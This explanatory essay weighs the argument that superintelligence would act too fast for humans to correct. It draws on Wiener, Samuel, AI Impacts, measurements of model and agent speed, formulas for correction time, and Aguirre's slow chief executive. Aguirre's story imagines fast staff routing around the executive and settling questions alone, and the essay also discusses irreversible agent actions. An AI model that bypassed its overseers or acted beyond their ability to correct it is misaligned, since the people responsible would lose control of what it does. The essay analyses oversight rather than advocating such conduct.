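# Is superintelligence too fast for humans to correct, and is that a reason to ban it?

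## What is the argument from speed for banning superintelligence?

Superintelligence is the usual name for an AI system, so far hypothetical, that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some scientists and campaigners want governments to prohibit its development, as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, did in an October 2025 statement that the encyclopedia entry *Superintelligence ban* quotes. They give various reasons. One is that such a system would think and act so fast that nobody could notice its mistakes, understand them and put them right in time. As a set of premises, this argument from speed runs as follows:

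1. A superintelligence would think and act much faster than people.
2. Correcting an error takes people time.
3. Some of the system's errors would become irreversible within that time.
4. No substitute for human correction is reliable enough.
5. Nobody should build something that people cannot correct and that could cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion is that nobody should build a superintelligence. Those who favour a ban add that the law should forbid it.

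In this argument, oversight means people watching what a system does, with the power to intervene. Correction is what they do when something goes wrong: they detect the error, understand it, decide what to do and act before the harm is irreversible. The correction time is the total time these stages take, and premise 3 compares it with the time the harm takes to become permanent. How much faster the machine thinks alone does not determine which is longer. A machine could think a million times faster than its operators and still be correctable if its mistakes took a year to do lasting damage.

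Premises 1 to 4 are factual claims or forecasts, which evidence can support or undermine. Premise 5 is a judgement about which risks are acceptable. The argument also has an unstated premise, that a superintelligence would make serious errors. A machine that always did what its owners wanted, and would still want on reflection, would need no correction at any speed. Speed is dangerous only because it would prevent people from correcting other faults, such as misalignment, where a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

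### Fast minds, many minds and better minds

A system can be superintelligent without being especially fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves by adding more of them or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives Bostrom's definition of this last form as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind, so it need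 not be any faster.

The argument from speed applies best to a speed superintelligence. Premise 1, as stated, would be false of a quality superintelligence working at a human pace, though its overseers might still run out of time because they would need longer to understand what it was doing. In an earlier piece for Edge, Bostrom called faster processing the most obvious advantage of machines but thought that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more. He also held that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a very fast mind of ordinary quality could use its extra thinking time to design a better mind.

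A related distinction, between serial speed and parallel scale, matters more for oversight. Serial speed is how fast one line of thought advances, with each step waiting for the one before. Parallel scale is how many copies or lines of thought run at once. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one.

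Running many copies of a system and running one copy faster call for different responses from an overseer. If a company runs a thousand copies at human pace, it can in principle hire a thousand supervisors, though that would be expensive. If it runs one line of thought a thousand times faster than a person, more supervisors help very little, because somebody still has to read, understand and decide, and dividing the work can't make a single judgement faster than one person can make it. According to the guide, companies and governments also tend to move more slowly than their own members. A shop employee can stop a thief on the spot, but the company did any thinking it contributed months or years earlier, when it wrote the procedures. Quick institutional responses therefore work mainly for errors that somebody foresaw.

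### Wiener's article of 1960

Most of the argument is more than sixty years old. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore interfere with it whenever they like. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who had programmed it.

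Wiener allowed that people might come to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but he worried that they might do so long after the machine had finished its task. Criticism of the machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". To avoid disaster, he wrote, human understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance. His argument does not require the machine to be more intelligent than people. It is enough that the machine acts far faster than they do, as machines already did over a limited range of tasks when Wiener wrote. A modern advocate of a ban needs superintelligence for other parts of the argument, to explain why the stakes would be catastrophic and why it is doubtful that any substitute for human correction would work.

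In each of his examples, correction fails at a different point. A driver sees a wall and has a working brake, but the car may hit the wall before the driver can react. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. He knows he is in trouble, and the spell that would save him may be in his master's library, but he could drown before he finds it. In Wiener's third example, perhaps the most useful, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The problem built up over months, and the owner could have shut the factory at any time, but did not know there was a reason to.

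This last point is the article's main one. Wiener wrote that "human action is a feedback action", meaning that people adjust what they do by comparing what is happening with what they intended. He compared the overseer of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because they no longer sense their body's position. Similarly, a person with a hand on the off switch has no real control if the information that would justify using it comes too late. An off switch shortens only the last stage of correction, because people still take as long as before to detect the error, understand it and decide what to do.

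Wiener went further in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), in a passage that bears on premise 4. He wrote that when people pursue a goal in stages, the feedback "goes through us" and they can turn back, but that catastrophe is much more likely when the feedback is built into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over. He also discussed "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, as when a failing pump empties itself instead of exploding. He thought them useful against a danger that people understand, but of very little value against one that nobody has recognised yet. The same doubt applies to any automatic stop, a mechanism that halts a system when it crosses a preset limit, because somebody has to know in advance which limit to set.

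None of this led Wiener to propose a ban. He concluded in 1960 that if people use a machine too fast and irrevocable for them to interfere with, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. His remedy addresses the numbered argument's unstated assumption, because a machine given the right aims beforehand would need less correction. But "quite sure" is a demanding standard, and a reader who doubts that anyone could meet it for a superintelligence needs only premise 5 to get from Wiener's warning to a ban.

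He discussed halting the technology in an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* in February 1964. He said that what people had learned about computers was irreversible, like the knowledge Adam and Eve took from the tree. But he added that people had restrained advances before, and that nobody has to use a new weapon just because it exists. The magazine also asked Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT. Fano answered, "You can never stop these things", and compared trying to stop them to keeping a river from the sea. He recommended dams and waterworks to control the flow.

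### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, rejected Wiener's conclusions about it in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. He insisted that only what someone has put into a machine can come out of it. In the version in Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past alarms over technology, he adds "Wiener to the contrary".

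This is a serious reply to part of Wiener's article. Wiener claimed that machines show originality and can transcend some of their designers' limitations, and he likened them to clever Greek slaves who ended up directing their Roman masters. That comparison is misleading if a machine has no will.

Samuel's account of where a machine's intentions come from doesn't affect the claims about time, because it gives nobody more time to react. The enchanted broom has no will of its own, yet it floods the house by doing exactly what the boy told it to do. The bottle factory also follows its owner's instructions exactly. A machine can carry out a badly chosen instruction, or produce an unforeseen consequence of a well-chosen one, before anybody sees the problem. Samuel even made an exception for "an infrequent case of malfunctioning", and people would need to catch a malfunction in a fast machine quickly.

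Samuel's premise that a programmer specifies a machine's intentions in advance also fits current AI less well than it fit the machines of 1960, which followed rules that programmers wrote down. As AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) points out, developers now produce AI systems by starting from random ones and repeatedly modifying them towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the mechanisms that result. One can still say that everything in such a system came from its training, but that is a weaker claim than Samuel's.

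Samuel never changed his mind. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two decades later, in comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later worries as an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged them largely unjustified. In the same comments, he credited the computer with a "million-fold increase in speed" over the brain. He thus accepted something close to premise 1 and still saw no threat, which is consistent for anyone who believes that machines only do what people have told them to.

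### Four kinds of speed

The fullest recent statement of the worry is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, which Katja Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in 2024. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. The argument has four steps. First, advancing AI may tend to produce very rapid change. Second, faster change leaves people with less meaningful control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random. Third, events could become so fast that human involvement is negligible. Fourth, a future without steady human influence will probably turn out badly by human standards.

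Grace and her colleagues use a car's stopping distance as an analogy. It is the distance the car covers while the driver reacts plus the distance it covers while braking, and perfect brakes would remove only the second. Elsewhere AI Impacts compares the situation to Tetris, the video game in which blocks fall faster and faster. Players have less time for each move, so their moves get worse until they lose. The difference between the analogies matters for premise 3. The car hits the wall at one moment, because of one identifiable, irreversible error, whereas a Tetris player can lose through many hurried moves, none of them fatal on its own. The AI Impacts argument covers both cases, while the numbered argument fits the car better.

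"Speed" can mean several things in this version of the argument, and AI Impacts lists four. In the numbered premises, it means that AI systems may act much faster than the human activity they replace, and the people who have to keep up are a system's operators. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* treats this kind of speed as one form of machine superiority, alongside quality of thought, number and ease of copying.

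The development of AI may itself be fast, with new systems following one another more quickly than comparable technologies did in the past. Researchers, safety testers and legislators could then fall behind even if every individual system worked at a human pace. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote in 2021 about "warning shots", early accidents that reveal a danger. If highly capable systems follow soon after the first significant warning shots, researchers and decision-makers have little time to apply the lesson.

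AI may also speed up the invention of other technologies, including weapons. People would still know how to build those weapons after the AI was switched off. Lastly, technological change of any sort may alter society faster than it used to. There would then be no single machine to stop, and correction would depend on slow institutions such as courts, schools and parliaments.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. A trading program that loses a fortune in a minute shows that machines can act quickly, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI research is accelerating. The remedies also differ. A limit on how fast a deployed system may act would help its operators, but not a legislature that is three generations of AI behind. A ban on superintelligence would help with all four only to the extent that superintelligence causes them, and weaker AI might be enough to cause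 some of them. AI Impacts also lists counterarguments, including that AI could speed up people's responses to danger as well as the dangers.

### One argument among several

The argument from speed is one of the ten in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. AI Impacts names only Carlsmith as having discussed it favourably, compared with four people for the argument that humans will build competent AI agents with the wrong goals. In a footnote, AI Impacts warns that the ten arguments often describe the same route to the same catastrophe in different terms, so it would be a mistake to add them up as if they were independent.

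Supporters of a ban often argue on grounds other than speed. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends a ban on research into more efficient AI algorithms. It argues that further breakthroughs might let people train dangerous systems on ordinary consumer hardware, where preventing them would be onerous and would fail sooner. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* relies on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that people can neither understand how advanced AI works nor predict what it will do. Slowing a machine down to human speed would give its overseers more time but would not answer Yampolskiy's objection. His objection does lend some support to the argument from speed, because people take longer to correct a system that is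 harder to understand.

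## How much faster than people can machines think?

People who defend premise 1 often begin with hardware. A human neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary computer processor runs at about 2 GHz, or two billion steps a second. The processor's rate is ten million times higher, a comparison Bostrom made in *Superintelligence*. To a mind that much faster than ours, a person's one-second pause would seem to last nearly four months.

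Both numbers are about right, but they describe the parts of a brain and of a computer. The argument depends on the speed ratio, meaning how many times faster a machine does a given piece of thinking than a person does. That depends on how many steps the thinking takes one after another. A person recognises a familiar face in a few tenths of a second, which is time for a neuron to fire several dozen times at most. The brain can use so few successive steps because tens of billions of neurons work at once. The same division could also give two million or two billion, because the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second and a typical one perhaps once.

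### From one token to the next

Today's leading AI systems are built on language models, which read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A model usually writes one token at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) counts roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A small model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 14 billion operations to write one token.

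The computation needed for each token explains only a small part of the missing speed, because chips do many operations at once. Nvidia's A100 chip can do 312 trillion a second, enough for more than 20,000 tokens. Moving data is the bigger obstacle, because the chip has to read the whole model out of memory for every token. This model takes up 14 gigabytes and the chip reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so a token takes at least 7 milliseconds and a single conversation gets at most about 145 tokens a second. In 7 milliseconds, a 2 GHz clock ticks 14 million times, while a neuron firing at 200 Hz can fire once. The model and the brain are not equally fast, since a token involves far more computation than one firing of a neuron. But producing a single token uses up most of the speed advantage that the chip's individual components have over neurons.

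The same reasoning gives a general ceiling on speed, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) expresses as memory bandwidth divided by model size. A model with 70 billion parameters occupies 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, so even the best conventional chip could generate at most a few tens of tokens a second for one user. On a phone, the formula allows about 19 tokens a second for a heavily compressed model with 8 billion parameters, roughly what phones achieve.

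Engineers can raise this speed limit in several ways. They can store the parameters less precisely, which leaves less data to read. They can use a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. They can also split the model among many chips, each of which reads only its share. Cerebras, a chip company, avoids reading from external memory by putting 44 gigabytes of memory on each wafer-sized chip, as Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*.

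Once memory is fast enough, the chips spend much of their time waiting for one another. *LIMINAL* (2025) modelled Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on up to 128 chips, and varied the time they take to synchronise from 0.2 to 10 microseconds. With about ten times the memory bandwidth of the HBM3 memory in common use, that delay became one of the main limits on speed. The model has 126 layers, and chips that share the work of a layer typically have to exchange results twice. By a rough calculation, if each exchange takes 2.5 microseconds, the delays add up to 0.63 milliseconds a token, which would cap the model at about 1,600 tokens a second however fast its memory was. For this reason, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) treats delay in the links between chips as more important than the amount of data the links can carry.

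Heat limits speed as well. Processor clocks have stayed at a few gigahertz for about twenty years because faster switching would give off more heat than the cooling could remove. None of these limits is permanent, and better engineering keeps easing some of them, but they mean we can't infer how fast a machine thinks from its clock speed.

### Ten million, ten thousand or a hundred

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has used the ten-million figure to persuade people that AI is dangerous. Listeners kept asking for a single story of how things go wrong, then would think of a way to avoid that outcome and go back to believing there was no risk. So Critch began interrupting the conversation to play a slow-motion video, filmed from a train, of people on a station platform who hardly move. The listener then has to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting ten million times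 faster than people. Those systems would get ten million years of experience in one calendar year, and humans would seem to them about as active as plants.

Critch found this more persuasive than any one story, but several people who replied thought a ratio of ten million was far too high. One pointed out that modern hardware struggles to run the best programs for picking out objects in video at 60 frames a second, and those programs are much smaller than the systems people worry about. The same person thought a ratio of 100 was "totally plausible", especially for someone willing to spend 100 times the energy, and believed that most of the argument still holds at that speed. It probably does for thinking. At 100 times human speed, a machine does a century of thinking in a year, and an overseer who takes an hour over a decision gives it the equivalent of about four days. Others objected that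 physical actions would not speed up along with thinking, but that is a separate question.

Another reply is that a single ratio is too simple, because a system does not have to run its whole mind quickly. It could work out a skill slowly and then write a small, fast program to carry it out. The program could be like a fly's brain, which is inferior to a human's in almost every other way but fast enough to evade a human hand. A machine that reasons at ten times human speed might therefore act thousands of times faster in situations it had prepared for.

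Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from the same hardware but allow for more steps. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on their book's website, they claim that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, if not millions or billions. They compare a transistor that switches billions of times a second with a neuron that fires 100 times a second. They then suppose that reproducing the effect of one firing takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, which still leaves the machine 10,000 times faster.

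The estimate counts only operations that must happen in sequence. Operations that can run in parallel add no time, so the billions of operations behind each token do not refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not predicting what a full simulation of a neuron would take. Their thousand operations cover what a firing conveys, but not the computation that decides whether the neuron fires. They would be surprised if that computation needed well over a thousand more operations in sequence.

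The estimate omits travel time. Light covers only 15 centimetres in one tick of a 2 GHz clock, and a machine with anything like the brain's wiring would have to carry signals much further. A brain-like machine might be compact enough for this not to matter, but nobody has built one. The claim gives good reason to think that physics allows machines to think far faster than people, but it is not evidence that a superintelligence built in the next decade, perhaps on hardware like today's, would run 10,000 times faster than a person.

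### Words, tokens and bits

People speak at about 150 words a minute, which is 2.5 words or about 3.3 tokens a second. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second is about 30 times faster than a person talking, and one that writes 1,000 is about 300 times faster. Adults read English silently at roughly 240 words a minute, or a little over 5 tokens a second.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people act on about 10 bits of information a second, whatever they are doing. A fast typist hits about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. At one bit per letter, a token carries four or five bits, so speech comes to about 15 bits a second and a model writing 54 tokens a second to about 240. Zheng and Meister contrast the 10 bits with the billion or so that the senses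 take in every second. Their estimate measures how fast a person can turn thought into words or actions, and is weak evidence of how much the brain computes on the way.

In ordinary service, the leading models write much more slowly than the hardware comparison would suggest. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second on its highest reasoning setting. It found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 about as fast (*Claude Fable 5.1*; *Claude Debuts Another Opus*). Customers can buy more speed. Opus 5's fast mode runs at about 2.5 times its standard speed. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, on Cerebras chips at up to 14 times the standard rate (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). For Astra itself, the figure is up to 8 times (Harris, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, 2026).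 Smaller models run faster still, as NVIDIA has shown with its Groq 3 LPX accelerator and the programmer Simon Willison has noted of other systems (Willison, 2026).

| System | Output tokens a second | Multiple of human speech | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 16 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 54 | 16 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 19 | Artificial Analysis |
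| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | 225 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,200 | 360 | Willison |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | about 1,000 | NVIDIA |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas hardware | 17,000 | about 5,000 | Willison |

The last row comes close to the figure of 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares derived, but the model is far too weak to be a concern and runs on hardware that the startup Taalas designed around it. Small models are easier to run fast. The leading models, at the top of the table, write at 16 to 19 times the speed of speech, which is not far from the slowdown in Critch's video. Critch said the footage was slowed 100 times, but one viewer calculated from the frame rates that it was probably 26.

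These multiples can overstate or understate the machines' advantage. A model may need many more tokens than a person needs words. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the model takes 214 seconds to produce the first token of its answer because it reasons at length beforehand. At 54 tokens a second, it could generate about 11,500 tokens in that time, which would take a person nearly an hour to say aloud. But if an expert could answer the same question after a few minutes' thought, the model is no faster.

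Models also differ in how much they write to achieve similar results. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied on its main index of ability. Astra used about 60 million tokens to complete the index, and Fable used about 110 million. Fable writes slightly faster, but at these speeds it would still take about 1.6 times as long as Astra to write all its tokens.

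Speech is a poor measure of how fast people think, though, because much human thinking isn't in words. Models read much faster than they write because they can process all the tokens of a document together instead of one after another. GPT-6 Astra can take in a million tokens at once, or about 1,500 pages, which would take a person more than 50 hours to read.

### The time to finish a job

Timing whole tasks gives a better comparison, because it includes the false starts and the waiting. The "time horizons" published by the evaluation organisation METR don't provide this comparison, because they measure how long a task takes a skilled person, not the model.

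*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents that operate a desktop computer using screenshots, mouse and keyboard. On OSWorld, a benchmark of short office and system tasks, GPT-6 Astra on its low reasoning setting took about 90 seconds a task and scored 91 per cent. The human reference is 112 seconds and 72 per cent. The agent scored higher than people but was only about 1.25 times faster, although the model behind it writes many times faster than anyone can talk.

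The gap is wider on longer work. OSWorld 2.0 consists of professional workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, Astra on a high setting scored 75 per cent and averaged 15 minutes a task, about six times faster than the human median. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a slower time of roughly 40 minutes in the company's own simulations, which makes the model 2.4 times faster than people. GPT-5.6 Sol took 75 minutes in the same simulations. Both comparisons are approximate, because the agents did not finish every task and the tests differed in their setup and selection of tasks.

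An older comparison found a larger speed advantage. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) gave agents and human workers the same tasks from a range of occupations and compared their times on those that both completed. The agents took 88.3 per cent less time, so they were about 8.5 times as fast. Counting only completed tasks is a fair way to measure speed, but it excludes tasks on which an agent would have worked quickly towards a wrong result.

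On this evidence, present systems finish the work they can do between slightly faster and nine times faster than people. That is much less than their token rates suggest, partly because an agent spends some of its time on things other than writing. Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, a benchmark of knowledge work, in both standard and Ultrafast mode. Ultrafast writes up to 14 times faster, but Er reported that it finished the tasks only 5.6 times faster. If the full factor of 14 applied, writing took up about 88 per cent of the time in standard mode. Because of the other 12 per cent, even a model that wrote instantly would have finished less than nine times faster.

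Agents that use a desktop have to wait for the computer after each action. Aggarwal and colleagues found that standard software takes 2 to 3 seconds to carry out an action and return the next screenshot. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take more than 250 steps on average, so an agent that waited two seconds after each would spend over eight minutes waiting. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that returned screenshots in 2 to 28 milliseconds, but found that it could make agents slower overall, because a screenshot might arrive before a menu had opened and the agent would ask to wait or look again. The models had never trained on a computer that responded so fast.

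Making a model reason less can also slow it down. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per OSWorld task on its lowest reasoning setting and 268 on the middle one, even though it wrote more than twice as many tokens on the middle setting. On the lowest setting, it kept repeating actions that did not work.

Much of this delay comes from software and habits that suit people, and developers have good reason to remove it. The measured ratios are therefore better evidence about agents in 2026 than about a superintelligence, which might have tools designed for its own pace. They still show that a large increase in thinking speed can speed up work much less.

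### A thousand copies or one fast one

These figures are all for one copy of a model. Running many copies is much easier than making one copy faster. The speed of a single conversation is limited by how fast a chip can read the model's parameters from memory, but each time the chip reads them, it can use them for many conversations. In the example from *Human-Less LLM Serving*, a single conversation cannot exceed about 145 tokens a second, but the chip can do enough arithmetic for on the order of ten thousand tokens a second across all conversations. One chip could therefore serve something like a hundred conversations, each at close to the speed of one running alone. Adding chips increases the number of conversations almost in proportion, whereas speeding up any one of them takes special hardware. If a superintelligence ran on machines like these, its owners could run more copies of it far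 more cheaply than they could speed it up.

Suppose one company runs a thousand copies of a system at human pace, and another runs a single copy a thousand times faster. In a year, each company gets a thousand years' worth of thinking. But if a line of reasoning would take a person ten years and each step depends on the result of the last, the fast copy can finish it in less than four days, while the thousand copies still need about ten years unless one of them finds a shortcut.

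Most projects mix work that can be divided among many workers with work that has to happen in sequence. Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, the sequential part limits how much time extra workers can save. If a project would take one person a year and a tenth of it is sequential, a thousand copies of an AI working at human speed would finish it in about 37 days, and a million copies would save only a few more hours. A single copy working a thousand times as fast would finish in under nine hours.

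Many copies have other advantages. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that a successful agent can work in many jobs at once, while a human worker is restricted to one. A thousand copies can operate a thousand machines in different places, and wait for a thousand slow experiments without neglecting any. Each copy can also use all of its working text, a million tokens for GPT-6 Astra, on one job. A single copy doing all thousand jobs would have only a thousand tokens, less than two pages, for each.

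To some extent, one fast copy of an AI can do the work of many slow copies by switching between tasks. In the discussion of Critch's video, one person suggested that a very fast AI of human ability could talk to thousands of people on the phone at once and give each its full attention. At 750 tokens a second, GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle supply one side of about 225 spoken conversations at once, if switching between them took no time.

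When time is short, many copies can even think better than one. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared models that reasoned in one long chain with models that made several attempts in parallel. The single chain gained more accuracy from each token, but it produced fewer tokens per second, which limited its accuracy under a deadline.

Developers can combine the two, and total output then grows quickly. A thousand copies of GPT-6 Astra, each writing at its ordinary speed of 54 tokens a second, would produce text about as fast as ten thousand people could read.

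## Why does a slower overseer lose control of a faster system?

The four steps of correction (detecting, understanding, deciding and acting) form a loop, because people have to look again to see whether their change worked. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides much the same loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. Each step has to wait for the one before, so the delays add up.

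Detection is slow when checks are infrequent. An inspector who visits once a day will find a fault 12 hours after it starts, on average, however obvious it is. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year, which could not keep a room comfortable however powerful the heater. Understanding a fault takes time because people have to trace the symptom back to its cause. Deciding can take longer than it should, because stopping a system costs money and the alarm may be false. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists an overseer's authority, tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility among the factors that determine whether they can intervene at all. Acting is often the quickest step, since it may only take a switch. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work when an agent's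 actions are irreversible.

### How much harm a delay allows

Suppose an AI agent that handles refunds starts paying customers who have no right to one, at a cost of $100 a minute. The company takes 30 minutes to notice, 20 to find the cause, nine to agree to suspend the agent and one to do it. In the simplest model,

harm = rate of harmful action × correction time,

so the company loses $6,000. An instant off switch would save it $100, while noticing twice as fast would save $1,500. If the agent worked ten times faster and made mistakes in the same proportion, the same hour would cost $60,000. To hold the loss at $6,000, the company would have to complete all four steps in six minutes.

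Halving the correction time always halves the harm in this model. That is no longer true if the harm feeds on itself, as when a malicious program copies itself from one computer to the next. Then

harm = initial harm × 2^(correction time ÷ doubling time),

until there is nothing left to damage. If the program starts on one computer in a network of 1,000 and doubles its reach every minute, it fills the network in about ten minutes.

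| Correction time | Computers infected | Half that time | Computers infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 1,000 |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 32 |
| 2 minutes | 4 | 1 minute | 2 |

Becoming twice as fast lets a team that needs ten minutes save 97 per cent of the network, but it doesn't help a team that needs an hour. A team that needs two minutes loses only four of the 1,000 computers, but it would lose all of them if the program spread ten times faster, doubling every six seconds instead of every minute. Speeding up the machine can therefore suddenly turn a tolerable delay into a hopeless one, provided that the machine's own speed limits the growth.

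A single irreversible act is the extreme case, because correction helps only if it comes before the harm is permanent. Cutting the correction time from 60 minutes to 30 prevents all of the harm if it becomes permanent after 45 minutes, but none of it if it becomes permanent after one minute. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, likewise describes an approval request that comes only after an irreversible act as "notification rather than control".

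Both formulas treat the correction time as fixed, but a fast system can lengthen it by continuing to act while people investigate. Suppose a system has run for an hour before anyone suspects a fault. If people can review an hour of its activity in 30 minutes, they need an hour to catch up, because the system adds more activity while they work. If the review takes 54 minutes, they need nine hours. If it takes an hour or more, they never catch up unless they stop the system or settle for understanding only part of what it did. Stopping it first would cut the nine hours to 54 minutes. Pausing a system can therefore be worthwhile even when nobody knows what is wrong with it, as long as the pause is safe.

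### The slow chief executive

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, imagines a human chief executive who runs a rapidly growing company but experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's rate. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. A one-hour meeting takes up more than a working week. If the executive is away from six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning, each member of staff does about a year and a half of work. When the executive talks at an ordinary 150 words a minute, the staff hear three words a minute.

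The staff in this story mean well. When an engineer needs a ruling on a design that takes the executive five minutes to give, the engineer waits more than four hours, or ten weeks if the executive has just gone to bed. A sensible engineer starts settling small questions alone. For bigger ones, managers might send up a one-page summary with a recommended answer, and after the executive has agreed to a few dozen, they might ask for standing permission to handle similar cases themselves. Each change saves the company a great deal of time but leaves the executive knowing less about what the company is doing. Jack Clark (2025) retells the story in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter on AI research, and describes a company that has learned to "route around" its executive so that it can run in real time.

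Aguirre has also described the problem from the fast worker's side. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), he imagined running a thousand times faster than his employer, who has asked him to invent a fusion reactor. If he wanted to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, the answer would take hours or days to arrive, so even as a good employee he would probably just choose one himself.

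The factor of fifty is higher than any speed measured so far on whole tasks, where AI agents have been at most about nine times as fast as people. At nine times, an executive who slept for eight hours would miss 72 hours of company work, or nearly two working weeks, if the agents could work unattended for that long. The problem would be milder, but the staff would still have reason to stop waiting for answers.

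*Control Inversion* lists five requirements for meaningful human control. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A system's speed makes some of these much harder to meet than others. People can take their time setting boundaries before the system starts, and can shut it down in seconds once they decide to. Overriding a decision is much harder because somebody has to judge it before it takes effect. Understanding is the hardest to keep up, and people need it to know when to use the other four.

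Aguirre makes the stronger claim that people would fail to control even a perfectly aligned system, meaning one with the aims they wanted it to have. In the interview he explains that alignment and control are different. Parents are usually aligned with their children's interests, but their children do not control them. Employees may disagree with their chief executive about everything and still do what they are told. Aguirre thinks the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought between people and a superintelligence would make control impossible, "like a fern controlling General Motors".

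This is plausible as a claim about control, but it does not show that anyone would be worse off. The slow executive's company might do very well, and a child is generally better off not being in charge. Aguirre says people probably need a superintelligence to be aligned in order to survive it. The loss of control matters to the argument for a ban because alignment might turn out to be imperfect, and by then nobody could correct it. Aguirre allows that developers might in theory build a controllable superintelligence by formally verifying their systems and extending them gradually with extreme care. He thinks this would require them to reverse almost all their current priorities, and he has separately proposed limits on computing power.

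Chin and colleagues define control differently, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could stay in control of the things they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems involved. The slow executive would be in control as long as the company kept doing what the executive wanted, including when those wishes changed. The definition also means that people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence if those systems disrupt something people depend on.

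### More actions than anyone can review

An overseer can also fall behind a system that is no faster than a person if there are enough copies of it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each takes ten actions an hour that somebody ought to check. A reviewer who spends a minute on each action can check 60 of the 10,000 actions taken each hour, or 0.6 per cent. Checking them all would take 167 reviewers at any one time. If the agents run day and night, the company would need 700 reviewers, each working 40 hours a week without a break.

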